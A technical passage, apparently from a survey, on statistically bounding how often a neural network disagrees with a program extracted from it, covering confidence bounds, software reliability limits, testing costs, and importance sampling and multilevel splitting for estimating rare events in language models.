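The bound requires independent draws. Testing 10,000 strings of 100 symbols each covers a million positions but gives only 10,000 independent draws. If the network and the program disagree at every position in a string whenever they disagree at any, a test that finds no disagreements bounds the per-symbol rate at 3/10,000, not 3/1,000,000.

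The tester must also fix n in advance. Suppose someone plans three million tests to rule out a disagreement rate of 10⁻⁶, finds one disagreement, and then extends the run to 4.7 million tests, a size at which one disagreement would have been acceptable. Either plan alone would pass a program with d = 10⁻⁶ 5% of the time. Allowing the extension raises this to 7.6%, because a program that fails at three million tests can still pass at 4.7 million.

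### Allowing for some disagreements

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to a test with k disagreements. It is the value of d at which the chance of seeing k or fewer falls to 5%:

Σ (n choose j) dʲ (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, with j running from 0 to k.

When k = 0, only the term (1 − d)ⁿ remains, which gives the earlier formula. For small rates, the bound is again a constant divided by n. The constant is 3.0 for no disagreements, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 17.0 for ten. Three disagreements in a million tests therefore give a bound of 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows how many samples a tester needs to establish a given bound at 95% confidence.

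| Bound on d | With no disagreements | With one | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 170,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 1.7 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 17 billion |

The test in the first column needs the fewest samples, but it allows no disagreements, so it rejects many programs that meet the requirement. To pass it 95% of the time, a program needs a true disagreement rate about 58 times lower than the bound. If the test allows ten disagreements, which takes more samples, a rate 2.7 times lower is enough.

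### Hoeffding's inequality and RAExc

Many PAC guarantees use a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls below its expected value by γ or more is at most e^(−2nγ²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln 20/(2γ²), or about 1.5/γ².

Because γ is squared, the formula requires far more samples than necessary when disagreement is rare. Showing that d is below 10⁻⁶ after a test that finds no disagreements requires γ = 10⁻⁶ and therefore n = 1.5 trillion, compared with three million under the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and so has a variance of 1/4. A disagreement with probability 10⁻⁶ has a variance of about 10⁻⁶, so its observed frequency typically differs from the true rate by far less than the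 inequality's bound.

RAExc, Hong and colleagues' tool for extracting register automata, uses Hoeffding's inequality at disagreement rates where the bound is only modestly loose. In their experiments, the target agreement was 95%, the slack γ was five percentage points and the permitted error probability was 5%. These settings require 600 samples per test, of which at most 30 may be disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were above 10%, an observed rate of 5% or less would be more than γ below it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Passing the test therefore guarantees at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence.

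The Clopper–Pearson bound for 30 disagreements in 600 samples is about 6.7%, so the same result would support a claim of 93% agreement. With no disagreements in 600 samples, the bound would be 0.5%. Most of the gap between 10% and 0.5% comes from allowing 30 disagreements, and the rest comes from the inequality.

Hong and colleagues ran RAExc on 190 combinations of task, network and distance measure. RAExc uses the distance measure to also check whether small changes to an input alter the answer. In 142 runs, it stopped because it found a small change that altered both the program's answer and the network's. It accepted a program in 38 runs. The other ten runs were unresolved after ten rounds, seven of them because the program still disagreed with the network on more than 30 samples.

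The accepted programs agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the validation samples, with a median of 99.6%. That median corresponds to two or three disagreements in 600 samples, for which the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the disagreement rate is 1.0% or 1.3% if this is the only test run. The typical accepted program therefore disagreed with its network much less often than its formal guarantee allowed. It would still usually fail a stricter test that allowed no disagreements in 600 samples, because a program with a true disagreement rate of 0.4% would pass only 9% of the time.

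Hong and colleagues use the zero-failure formula for the stability check. RAExc accepts a program only if it finds no sampled input where the program and network agree but a small change to the input alters the program's answer. If none of 600 samples is such an input, these inputs make up at most 0.5% of the distribution, at 95% confidence. Each of the two guarantees can fail up to 5% of the time, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

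### Testing again after each repair

Once an extraction algorithm has revised its program in response to a counterexample, the earlier samples are no longer a fair test. The algorithm could add a special case for every input on which the program failed, and the program would eventually match the network on those samples, however often they disagreed elsewhere.

Drawing a fresh sample for each candidate program solves only part of the problem, because each additional candidate adds another chance that one will pass by luck. If 20 candidates all have disagreement rates just above the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

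Hong and colleagues note that their main guarantee covers a single round. To cover a loop of up to B rounds, they allow each round 1/B of the total permitted error probability. For ten rounds, this raises the sample size per round from 600 to 1,060. Their experiments used 600 in every round, so the provable confidence in 90% agreement over a loop of up to ten rounds is 50%. The actual risk was probably lower, since only 36 of the 180 runs that reached a result needed more than one round.

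When nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be, Angluin's schedule keeps the total under control. It gives round i an error probability of δ/2ⁱ. These add up to δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ. A program with a disagreement rate above ε passes n clean tests with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Requiring e^(−εn) ≤ δ/2ⁱ and taking logarithms gives

n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

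With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the first round needs 3.7 million samples and the tenth 9.9 million. Ten full rounds would take 68 million, although each failed round can stop at its first disagreement. The number of samples per round grows more slowly with error probabilities δ/(i(i + 1)), which also add up to δ. The tenth round then needs 7.7 million.

da Silva and Yovine use Angluin's schedule to extract grammars for nested brackets. On artificial targets they set ε and δ to 0.005, which makes the first test about 1,200 samples. For the transformer they raised both to 0.05 because each query was more expensive. The first test then has only 74 samples, and it can establish no more than 95% agreement at 95% confidence.

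Da Silva and Yovine draw trees uniformly, and several trees can produce the same string of brackets, so strings with more trees count more toward the disagreement rate that the guarantee bounds. In the version that never runs the network on unbalanced strings, the test compares the grammar with assumed answers for those strings, so a small disagreement rate in the test doesn't bound how often the grammar disagrees with the network itself.

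PAC guarantees also depend on the sampler in ordinary software testing. Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, apply the schedule to models of computer programs. (They write δ for the confidence rather than the error probability, so their formula contains 1 − δ.) Their example is a branch that a program takes only if two 64-bit integers are both zero. Uniformly random inputs reach it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so a PAC guarantee under that distribution could be correct whatever fault the branch contained.

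Chen and colleagues replace random inputs with a concolic tester, a tool that runs a program, records which branches it took and then solves for inputs that take different ones. They count each batch of paths as one sample and restart the tool after every batch to keep the samples independent. This makes rare branches much more likely to be tested, but the guarantee now bounds the probability that another run of the same tool, with the same settings, would find an error, instead of how often a user would meet one.

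### Adding prior beliefs

A confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over many repetitions. It doesn't give the probability that this program's disagreement rate d is below 10⁻⁶. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of d was before testing. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to dᵃ⁻¹(1 − d)ᵇ⁻¹. After n tests with k disagreements, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b act like counts of disagreements and agreements from earlier tests.

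If every value of d is equally plausible at the start, a and b are both 1. After n agreements, d then lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)) with probability 95%, which is nearly the rule of three. Other priors lead to different answers from the same million agreements:

| Prior | Value that d is below with 95% probability, before the test | After a million agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.95 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
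| Beta(½, ½) | 0.994 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Beta(1, 10⁸) | 3.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.97 × 10⁻⁸ |

The third prior represents someone who starts out about as confident as if they had already seen 100 million agreements. Another million hardly changes that person's view, so the low figure in the last column comes almost entirely from the prior. When the test finds no disagreements, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Even the first two priors, both common choices for someone with no particular knowledge, give expected rates that differ by a factor of two. If the test had found 50 disagreements, those rates would differ by only 1%.

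The Bayesian version with a uniform prior also gives the chance of future agreement. If the network and program have agreed on all n inputs tested, the chance that they agree on all of the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million agreements, they have about a 50% chance of agreeing on all of the next million inputs and about a 0.1% chance of agreeing on all of the next billion.

### What software engineers concluded

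*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies the same arithmetic to software that controls aircraft. It assumes that each input has a fixed probability p of causing a failure, so the probability that n inputs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the rule of three. A typical requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

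Reliability growth models estimate the failure rate of the final version of a program from the history of repairs made during testing. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. The estimates for five other programs were between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

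Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the returns diminish because frequent faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it removes less risk. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except a long run without a failure caused by the repair.

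An extraction loop that learns from random counterexamples also finds the common disagreements first. A tester can learn little from the disagreement rates of successive programs about how rare the remaining disagreements are or how much harm they do.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect one failure at the required rate in 16 days. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, because slow systems usually need more computing time per input and someone has to check each answer. Neural networks often fit the exception better, because a tester can run many copies faster than users would, and the extracted program supplies the answer for comparison.

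Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible. They argued that longer tests make other doubts matter more, such as whether the testing equipment and the check for correct answers can be trusted. For a network and a program, the check is a simple comparison of their answers, but when the network's top two scores are nearly equal, rounding differences between two kinds of chip can change its answer. At disagreement rates near 10⁻⁹, such cases could outnumber the disagreements that users would meet.

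The lowest failure probability that testing can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software it covers, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

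Their 2011 article gives more weight to the probability that the software has no faults at all. Good design practice or a proof may be evidence that it has none, without showing how often faulty software would fail. For extraction, the equivalent is the probability that d is exactly zero. Huang and colleagues provide this kind of evidence by proving that their unpruned program matches the network if layer normalisation behaves like a constant.

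How much a clean test raises the probability that d = 0 depends heavily on how the tester spreads the remaining probability over other rates. If the tester gives d = 0 a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly, a million agreements raise the probability of perfect agreement to 99.9999%. If the tester instead spreads the rest according to the Beta(1, 10⁸) prior from the table, they raise it only to 50.2%, because a program with a disagreement rate near 10⁻⁸ would almost certainly have passed too.

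### A network with no errors in 2.2 million checks

Weiss and colleagues mention a network that imitated a transducer (an automaton that produces output) and made no errors on 2.2 million development samples, but made some on a later blind test. *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization* (Gorman and Sproat, 2016) describes the original experiment, in which a recurrent network turned digits into Russian number words with the correct case and gender. The training answers came from an existing text-to-speech system with a hand-built grammar, so the network's errors were disagreements with a program, although the program existed before the network.

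Gorman and Sproat collected 22 million distinct examples for numbers from one to a million and held out 2.2 million as a development set. After a day of training, the network made no errors on that set. On another 240,000 held-out items it made a few errors, at a rate below 0.0001. It read 9801 as 9701, for example, with all the grammatical endings correct. Gorman and Sproat considered such mistakes a serious obstacle to using the network for speech, because listeners could not notice them.

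The development set contained no errors, so the rule of three bounds the error rate at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, the 240,000 items in the smaller set would contain a third of an error on average. A more exact check assumes that both sets are independent draws from one distribution. The smaller set holds 9.8% of the items, so if there were k errors in total, the probability that all of them fell in that set is 0.098ᵏ. This is about 10% for one error, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. Gorman and Sproat give no count and note that the number varied between training runs, but "a few" errors would be hard to attribute to chance.

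The more likely explanation is that the two sets were not comparable samples. The development set came from a list of distinct examples. Gorman and Sproat don't say how they drew the test items, but they call them tokens, a word usually used for items in running text, where common numbers recur. If the list covered the range evenly, 90% of its numbers had six digits and only 0.9% had four, like 9801. Short numbers had already caused problems because the training data contained too few of them, so Gorman and Sproat had added 240,000 short examples.

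The development set may also have lost its independence, since developers generally use such a set to compare versions of a network and decide when to stop training. If that happened here, the perfect score was partly a result of selection, as it is when an extraction algorithm reuses its test samples.

Whichever explanation is right, the bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ could hold only for new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the development set. For inputs from any other distribution, the bound must be adjusted with the density-ratio correction from the previous section, which requires knowing both distributions.

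A smaller experiment in the same paper has a related problem. After training on 28,000 examples, a second network made no errors on 1,000 random numbers, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its error rate. But 56% of those numbers were in the training data. Only about 440 tests used numbers the network had never seen, so the bound for unseen numbers rises to 0.7%.

### What billions of runs cost

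Bounding the disagreement rate at 10⁻⁹ takes three billion runs without a disagreement. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it reads. The table gives the time one chip sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second would take to process three billion inputs of 100 tokens each.

| Weights used per token | Operations per input | Time for three billion inputs |
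|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 × 10⁷ | 10 minutes |
| 8 billion | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.5 years |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 190 years |

The time in the first row is optimistic because small networks rarely use a chip's full capacity, but even a run a hundred times longer would take less than a day. Billions of random tests are often practical for the networks from which researchers have extracted short, readable programs. A well-funded laboratory could also run the tests on an eight-billion-weight model, since a thousand chips would finish in about 13 hours.

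Realistic inputs are so long that sampling them is infeasible for the largest models. Conversations of 10,000 tokens would take a hundred times as long as the table shows, or 19,000 years on one chip for a model with a trillion weights. A proof that the network and the program agree on part of the input space would leave only the rest to sample. Without such a proof, tightening the bound from 10⁻⁹ to the 10⁻¹⁰ used in the earlier example, where one disagreement in 10,000 was harmful, multiplies every figure by ten.

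## Steering samples towards disagreement: importance sampling and multilevel splitting

Random testing spends almost every run on inputs where the network and the program agree. Two methods put more of the runs near disagreements and then correct the count. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution and gives each disagreement a weight that corrects for the change. Multilevel splitting starts from ordinary inputs, keeps those closest to a disagreement, copies them and repeats. Both methods date from the 1950s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). When disagreements are very rare, either method can take thousands of times less computation than random sampling, provided that some property of an input, with the margin the obvious candidate, shows how close it is to a disagreement.

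### Reweighting inputs from another distribution

As before, p(x) is the probability of input x under D. Let A be the set of inputs on which the network and the program differ. The disagreement rate d is the sum of p(x) over A. Now choose a proposal distribution q that gives some probability to every input in A that D can produce. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

d = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)], with both sums over A.

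The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, where each input contributes p(x)/q(x) if the network and program disagree on it and zero if they agree. A tester can therefore estimate d by drawing n inputs from q, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the disagreements and dividing by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is d. The method uses the same density-ratio formula as the earlier discussion of deployment, with q as the distribution the tester samples and D as the one on which the tester wants to know the disagreement rate.

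Suppose D produces strings of 20 random bits, and the network and program disagree only when all 20 are 1s. Then d is 2⁻²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. A proposal that makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.9 produces the all-1s string 12% of the time, with weight 2⁻²⁰/0.9²⁰ = 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand draws from the proposal contain about 122 disagreements and estimate d with a relative error of 8.5%. Sampling directly from D would need about 145 million draws to reach the same error.

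How well this works depends on the variance of the estimate:

variance = (1/n) · [Σ p(x)²/q(x) − d²], with the sum over A.

If q equals p, the variance is d(1 − d)/n, the same as for random sampling. The variance becomes very large if q gives little probability to a disagreement that is fairly common under D, because p(x)² is then divided by a very small q(x). The best proposal is D restricted to the disagreement set, with q(x) = p(x)/d on A and zero elsewhere. Every draw is then a disagreement with weight d, so the variance is zero and one draw gives d exactly. Constructing this proposal requires knowing d and all of A, so practical methods approximate it by making inputs more likely when some computable score is high.

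### ITGIS and MHIS

Wu and Hilton built two such methods for language models. The rare event is the model giving a chosen target token the highest score of any next token. The inputs are strings sampled from D, with the token at each position drawn independently.

The simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts the distribution at each position separately. It relies on the gradient of the target's score, which gives a linear estimate of how much the score would change if any given token stood at any given position. The method works in rounds:

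1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, which is D itself in the first round.
2. Compute the gradient for each input and average over the batch. Every token v at every position i now has a score sᵢ(v).
3. Set the new probability of v at position i proportional to pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T), where T is a constant called the temperature.
4. Repeat, using a moving average of the scores in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it.

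Every batch also yields an importance-sampling estimate, and the final estimate is their average. Wu and Hilton used 256 batches of 256 inputs. The average is unbiased even though the proposal keeps changing, because each batch's proposal depends only on earlier batches.

The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves from D. If a token has a probability of 0.1% and its score is 3 higher than every other token's, its probability rises to about 2% at T = 1 and about 29% at T = 0.5. A lower temperature produces the event more often but concentrates the draws on fewer kinds of input. Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one that worked best on events with probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, which are common enough to check by ordinary sampling.

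ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target score that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. No single token raises that score on average, so ITGIS has no token to sample more often.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. Writing M(x) for the target's score, its proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T).

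We cannot sample from this distribution directly because we do not know the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. MHIS instead uses a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current input. At each step, it picks a random position, computes the gradient there and proposes a replacement token, favouring tokens that should raise the score according to the gradient. It then runs the network on the changed input and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how likely the old and new inputs are under q, corrected for how likely the walk is to propose the change and its reverse. Over a long enough walk, it visits inputs in proportion to q(x). Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048.

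The weight p(x)/q(x) equals Z · exp(−M(x)/T), where Z is the unknown constant. The same walk supplies an estimate of Z, which turns the result into a weighted share:

estimate of d = (sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over visited inputs where the event occurs) / (the same sum over all visited inputs).

The method is no longer exactly unbiased when Z is estimated or the walk is too short. The denominator is also hard to estimate accurately, because inputs with low scores carry large weights but are rarely drawn from q. Wu and Hilton found that the choice of method for estimating Z made little difference in practice and that most of the error came from other steps.

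### Using the margin as the score

Disagreement has no fixed target token, so both methods can use the margin in place of the target's score. The margin rises towards zero as the network gets closer to contradicting the program. The weights keep the same form. To compute the gradient, a tester holds the program's answer and its strongest rival fixed, then subtracts the gradient of the answer's score from that of the rival's score.

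Wu and Hilton tested fixed tokens in language models of one to four layers, not networks against extracted programs, so only the algebra supports this substitution. One weakness is that the program's answer can change abruptly when one token changes, which makes the margin jump in a way the gradient does not predict.

Parity is an extreme example because flipping any bit changes the program's answer. Suppose the program answers "odd" and the network scores "odd" at 4.0 and "even" at 1.0, for a margin of −3. After one flip, the program answers "even", and a network that still agrees might score "even" at 4.0 and "odd" at 1.0, so the margin is −3 again. But a calculation that holds the program's answer at "odd" would give +3, falsely predicting a disagreement, even if it predicted the network's new scores perfectly. The same error would occur for every bit in the string.

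This wastes the guidance but does not bias the estimate, because ITGIS weights its draws by their true probabilities and MHIS recomputes the real margin before it accepts a change. If the program takes little compute to run, a tester can fix most of the problem by running it with every possible replacement at the chosen position and predicting each margin against the program's new answer.

The reference distribution D also limits how both methods can be used. ITGIS requires independent positions. If D picks a length first and then each symbol independently, the tester can run ITGIS once per length and combine the results. MHIS can handle dependent positions because it only needs the ratio of p at the new input to p at the old one. But if D contains only balanced bracket strings, changing a single bracket always breaks the balance. The ratio is then zero, so the walk never leaves its starting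 point. To move, it needs steps that change matching brackets together.

### An estimate eleven times too low

An importance sampling estimate can be unbiased and still be far from the true value in nearly every run. Suppose a network disagrees with its program on two triggers, which have probabilities 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ under D, so d is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The margin rises steadily as an input approaches the first trigger but not as it approaches the second. A proposal built from margins therefore produces the first trigger on half its draws and the second on one draw in a billion.

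With 10,000 draws, about 5,000 hit the first trigger, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and the standard error calculated from the draws is 1% of that. The second trigger almost certainly doesn't appear in the draws, so the tester reports a rate that is eleven times too low but looks precise because the standard error is small.

The method is still unbiased, because very rare runs make up for the missing probability. A draw that hits the second trigger has a weight of 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁹ = 10,000, so one such draw among 10,000 adds 1 to the estimate. This happens in about one run in 100,000, and averaged over all runs, these draws contribute exactly the missing 10⁻⁵. The true standard error is 0.003, about 300,000 times the reported one, but this can't be detected from the draws in a typical run.

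A common precaution is to draw part of the sample from D itself. If a tenth of the draws come from D, no weight can exceed 10, so the freak run disappears. The ordinary runs hardly improve, though, because a thousand draws from D have only a 1% chance of containing a trigger of probability 10⁻⁵.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and counterexamples

The disagreements that a search finds still support a lower bound on d. One such bound, which requires no statistics, is the total probability of the distinct disagreeing inputs found so far. It is usually tiny. If D is uniform over strings of 100 bits, a million distinct counterexamples prove only that d is at least about 8 × 10⁻²⁵.

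A statistical lower bound does far better. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and has mean d, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it reaches 20 times d is at most 5%. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower bound on d, however bad the proposal was. In the two-trigger example, the typical run gives a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁸. After finding the first trigger, the tester can fix a region of inputs that contain it, draw a fresh sample and estimate the disagreement rate within that region alone. No weight is extreme there, so the lower bound can rise to just under 10⁻⁶.

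There is no similar way to get a useful upper bound on the disagreement rate. Let W be the largest value of p(x)/q(x) over all disagreements, found or not. The disagreement rate under D is at most W times the rate under q, so n draws from q without a disagreement give a 95% upper bound of 3W/n. This improves on the rule of three only if W is below 1, which means the proposal makes every disagreement more likely than D does. The tester would have to know this even for disagreements that nobody has found. Taking a tenth of the sample from D guarantees that W is at most 10, but the resulting bound of 30/n is worse than the 3/n from sampling only from D.

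A single counterexample, such as one of those that Weiss and colleagues found, proves that d is not zero but gives almost no information about its size. Wu and Hilton point out that any search for bad inputs can become an importance sampler if someone can calculate the ratios p(x)/q(x). This is possible for an automated search that draws tokens from explicit distributions. When a person tries whatever inputs seem promising, nobody can write down q(x), so the counterexamples they find can't be weighted to estimate d.

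### Multilevel splitting

Splitting avoids the need for a good proposal by breaking one very rare event into several common ones. Choose thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with the last equal to zero. A margin above a high threshold is also above every lower one, so

P(margin ≥ 0) = P(margin ≥ L₁) · P(margin ≥ L₂ given margin ≥ L₁) · … · P(margin ≥ 0 given margin ≥ L_{K−1}).

A margin of exactly zero is a tie between two answers, which this formula counts as a disagreement. If each factor is around 0.1, a modest sample can estimate it. The tester begins with, say, 1,000 inputs (usually called particles) from D. The first threshold is the margin that the top 100 exceed, which makes the first factor 0.1. The tester discards the other 900 and copies the survivors at random until there are 1,000 particles again.

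At this point many particles are duplicates, so each one makes a series of random moves. For strings with independent symbols, a move can pick a position, draw a new symbol there from D, and keep the change only if the margin stays at or above the threshold. After enough moves, the particles behave like fresh draws from D restricted to inputs that meet that threshold. The tester then sets the next threshold and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero. These moves use no gradient, so they avoid the problems that abrupt changes in the program's answer cause for gradient-based proposals.

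Multilevel splitting can estimate a rate of 10⁻⁹ as the product of nine factors of 0.1. With 1,000 independent particles, the relative variance of each estimated factor is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The nine variances add up to about 0.081, so the relative error of the whole estimate is about √0.081 ≈ 0.28. The method needs 1,000 initial runs of the network plus eight rounds of moves, or about 800,000 runs in total if every particle makes 100 moves per round. Random sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same relative error.

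The figure of 0.28 is an ideal that assumes the particles at each level are independent draws from the right distribution. In fact, each group of 1,000 descends from 100 survivors, and with too few moves the copies stay close to their ancestors and the real error is larger. Keeping half of the particles at each level would lower the ideal error to about 0.17, but it would take about 30 levels and so more than three times as many moves.

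The version that sets its thresholds from the current particles is usually called adaptive multilevel splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that engineers also call it subset simulation. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved that its estimate is unbiased no matter how many particles the tester removes at each step, as long as the replacements are exact draws from the restricted distribution.

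### Splitting for image networks

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted multilevel splitting to neural networks. Their method estimates the probability that an input violates a property. They wanted an alternative to formal verification, which determines only whether any input violates the property. If some inputs do, verification doesn't measure how common they are, and if none do, proving that may take too much computation.

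For image classifiers, they draw slightly altered versions of one image and estimate how often the predicted class changes. Their score for each version is the classifier's highest output for any other class minus its output for the original class. This is exactly the margin for a program that always returns the original class, so the experiment already measures a disagreement rate, though only for a trivial program and a small neighbourhood of one image. An extracted program would replace the constant class with g(x), which changes from input to input.

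In verification problems, there may be no violation to find, in which case the thresholds keep rising without ever reaching zero and the algorithm never stops. Webb and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule. The algorithm multiplies the factors as it goes and returns zero once the product falls below a chosen cut-off. The finished estimate would also have been below the cut-off, but the true probability may not be. A zero estimate therefore doesn't provide an upper confidence bound, because the particles may have gathered in the wrong place.

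### Runs that follow the wrong route

Particles gather in the wrong place when several routes lead to the rare event and the score favours a poor one. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, studied this with a simulated object that moves at random in a landscape with two valleys. The rare event is that the object crosses from one valley to the other, through an upper or a lower channel, before falling back. They proved that splitting is unbiased for such paths whatever the score, then ran the algorithm six million times with 100 paths per run.

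When the score was the object's horizontal position, 99% of the runs that produced an estimate used only the lower channel and gave 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ on average. About one run in 2,500 used only the upper channel and gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The mean over all runs was 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹, and roughly three quarters of it came from the upper-channel runs. Someone who ran the method a hundred times would probably get an estimate near 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ with a narrow confidence interval. Specialists call this apparent bias. When the score was the distance from the starting point, the runs divided almost evenly between the channels and the estimates varied much less.

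For an equivalent example with a network, suppose one input in a thousand has a margin above −2. Nearly all of these inputs lie on a route that leads to disagreement with probability 10⁻⁶, and one in 10,000 of them lies on a route that leads there with probability 0.1. The first route contributes 10⁻⁹ to d and the second 10⁻⁸. Among 1,000 independent particles at this threshold, the expected number on the second route is 0.1, so about 90% of runs have none there and return roughly 10⁻⁹. The true rate is again eleven times the usual estimate. The other 10% of runs overstate the rate about tenfold, which makes the average over all runs correct.

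Because the estimate is unbiased, its average is the same for every score, so a tester can check it by repeating it with different scores, such as the margin and a measure from the network's inner layers. If the confidence intervals don't overlap, at least one score needs more runs. For a rarer crossing, Bréhier and colleagues could not get the intervals for three scores to overlap even with six million runs. Overlap is weaker evidence that the runs are sufficient, because both scores may miss the same route.

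Small implementation errors can make the estimate far too low. Experiments compared the correct algorithm with two slightly incorrect versions, which mishandled ties or copied paths from the wrong point. In one test with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, one of these versions returned 1.4 × 10⁻¹² on average. Ties need particular care with strings, because copies that have not yet moved share exactly the same margin.

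### Splitting inside the network

Splitting is awkward to apply to text because changing a single token can change the margin a lot. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) present Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which uses activations as particles instead of texts. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. GA-AMLS uses the last such vector, just before the final normalisation and the conversion to token scores.

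The method first runs the network on 65,536 inputs from D and records their activations. It transforms these so that the coordinates have similar spread and no linear correlation, then fits a separate Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, to each coordinate. The particles are 2,000 of the recorded activations, and the score is the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token.

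At each level the algorithm raises the threshold to a quantile (set to 0.6) of the current scores, copies the survivors and moves every particle 900 times. Each move combines random noise with a small step towards activations that are more typical under the fitted distribution. The algorithm rejects any move that takes the score below the threshold and applies the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule to the rest. The "gradient" in the algorithm's name refers to the small step, which pulls particles back towards plausible activations while the rising threshold pushes them towards the rare event. During the first 126 moves the algorithm tunes the step size so that it accepts about 57% of proposals.

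Each move requires computing only the network's last step, but 2,000 particles making 900 moves each require 1.8 million such computations per level. Parulekar and Liu report that an estimate made this way takes three to seven times as long as one from ITGIS or MHIS.

The larger drawback is that the estimate is a probability under the fitted distribution, and the sampler may reach activations that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu describe their figures as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds and recommend combining them with tests on real inputs.

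Disagreement with a program adds a complication that a fixed target token does not have. The program reads inputs, and a particle in activation space has no input, so its margin is undefined. One way round this is to treat each possible answer y of the program separately:

d = Σ P(g(x) = y) · P(network's top answer is not y, given g(x) = y), with the sum over all answers y.

The tester would group the sampled inputs by the program's answer, fit a distribution to each group's activations, and run the splitting algorithm once per group. This is practical when the answer is "accept" or "reject", or the next symbol from a small alphabet, but not when it is a whole output string, because almost every input would form its own group. Parulekar and Liu's experiments used only fixed target tokens in small transformers.

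### Averaging over sampled answers

Some recent methods look similar but address a different problem, estimating how often a language model's randomly sampled responses to one fixed prompt are of a certain kind.

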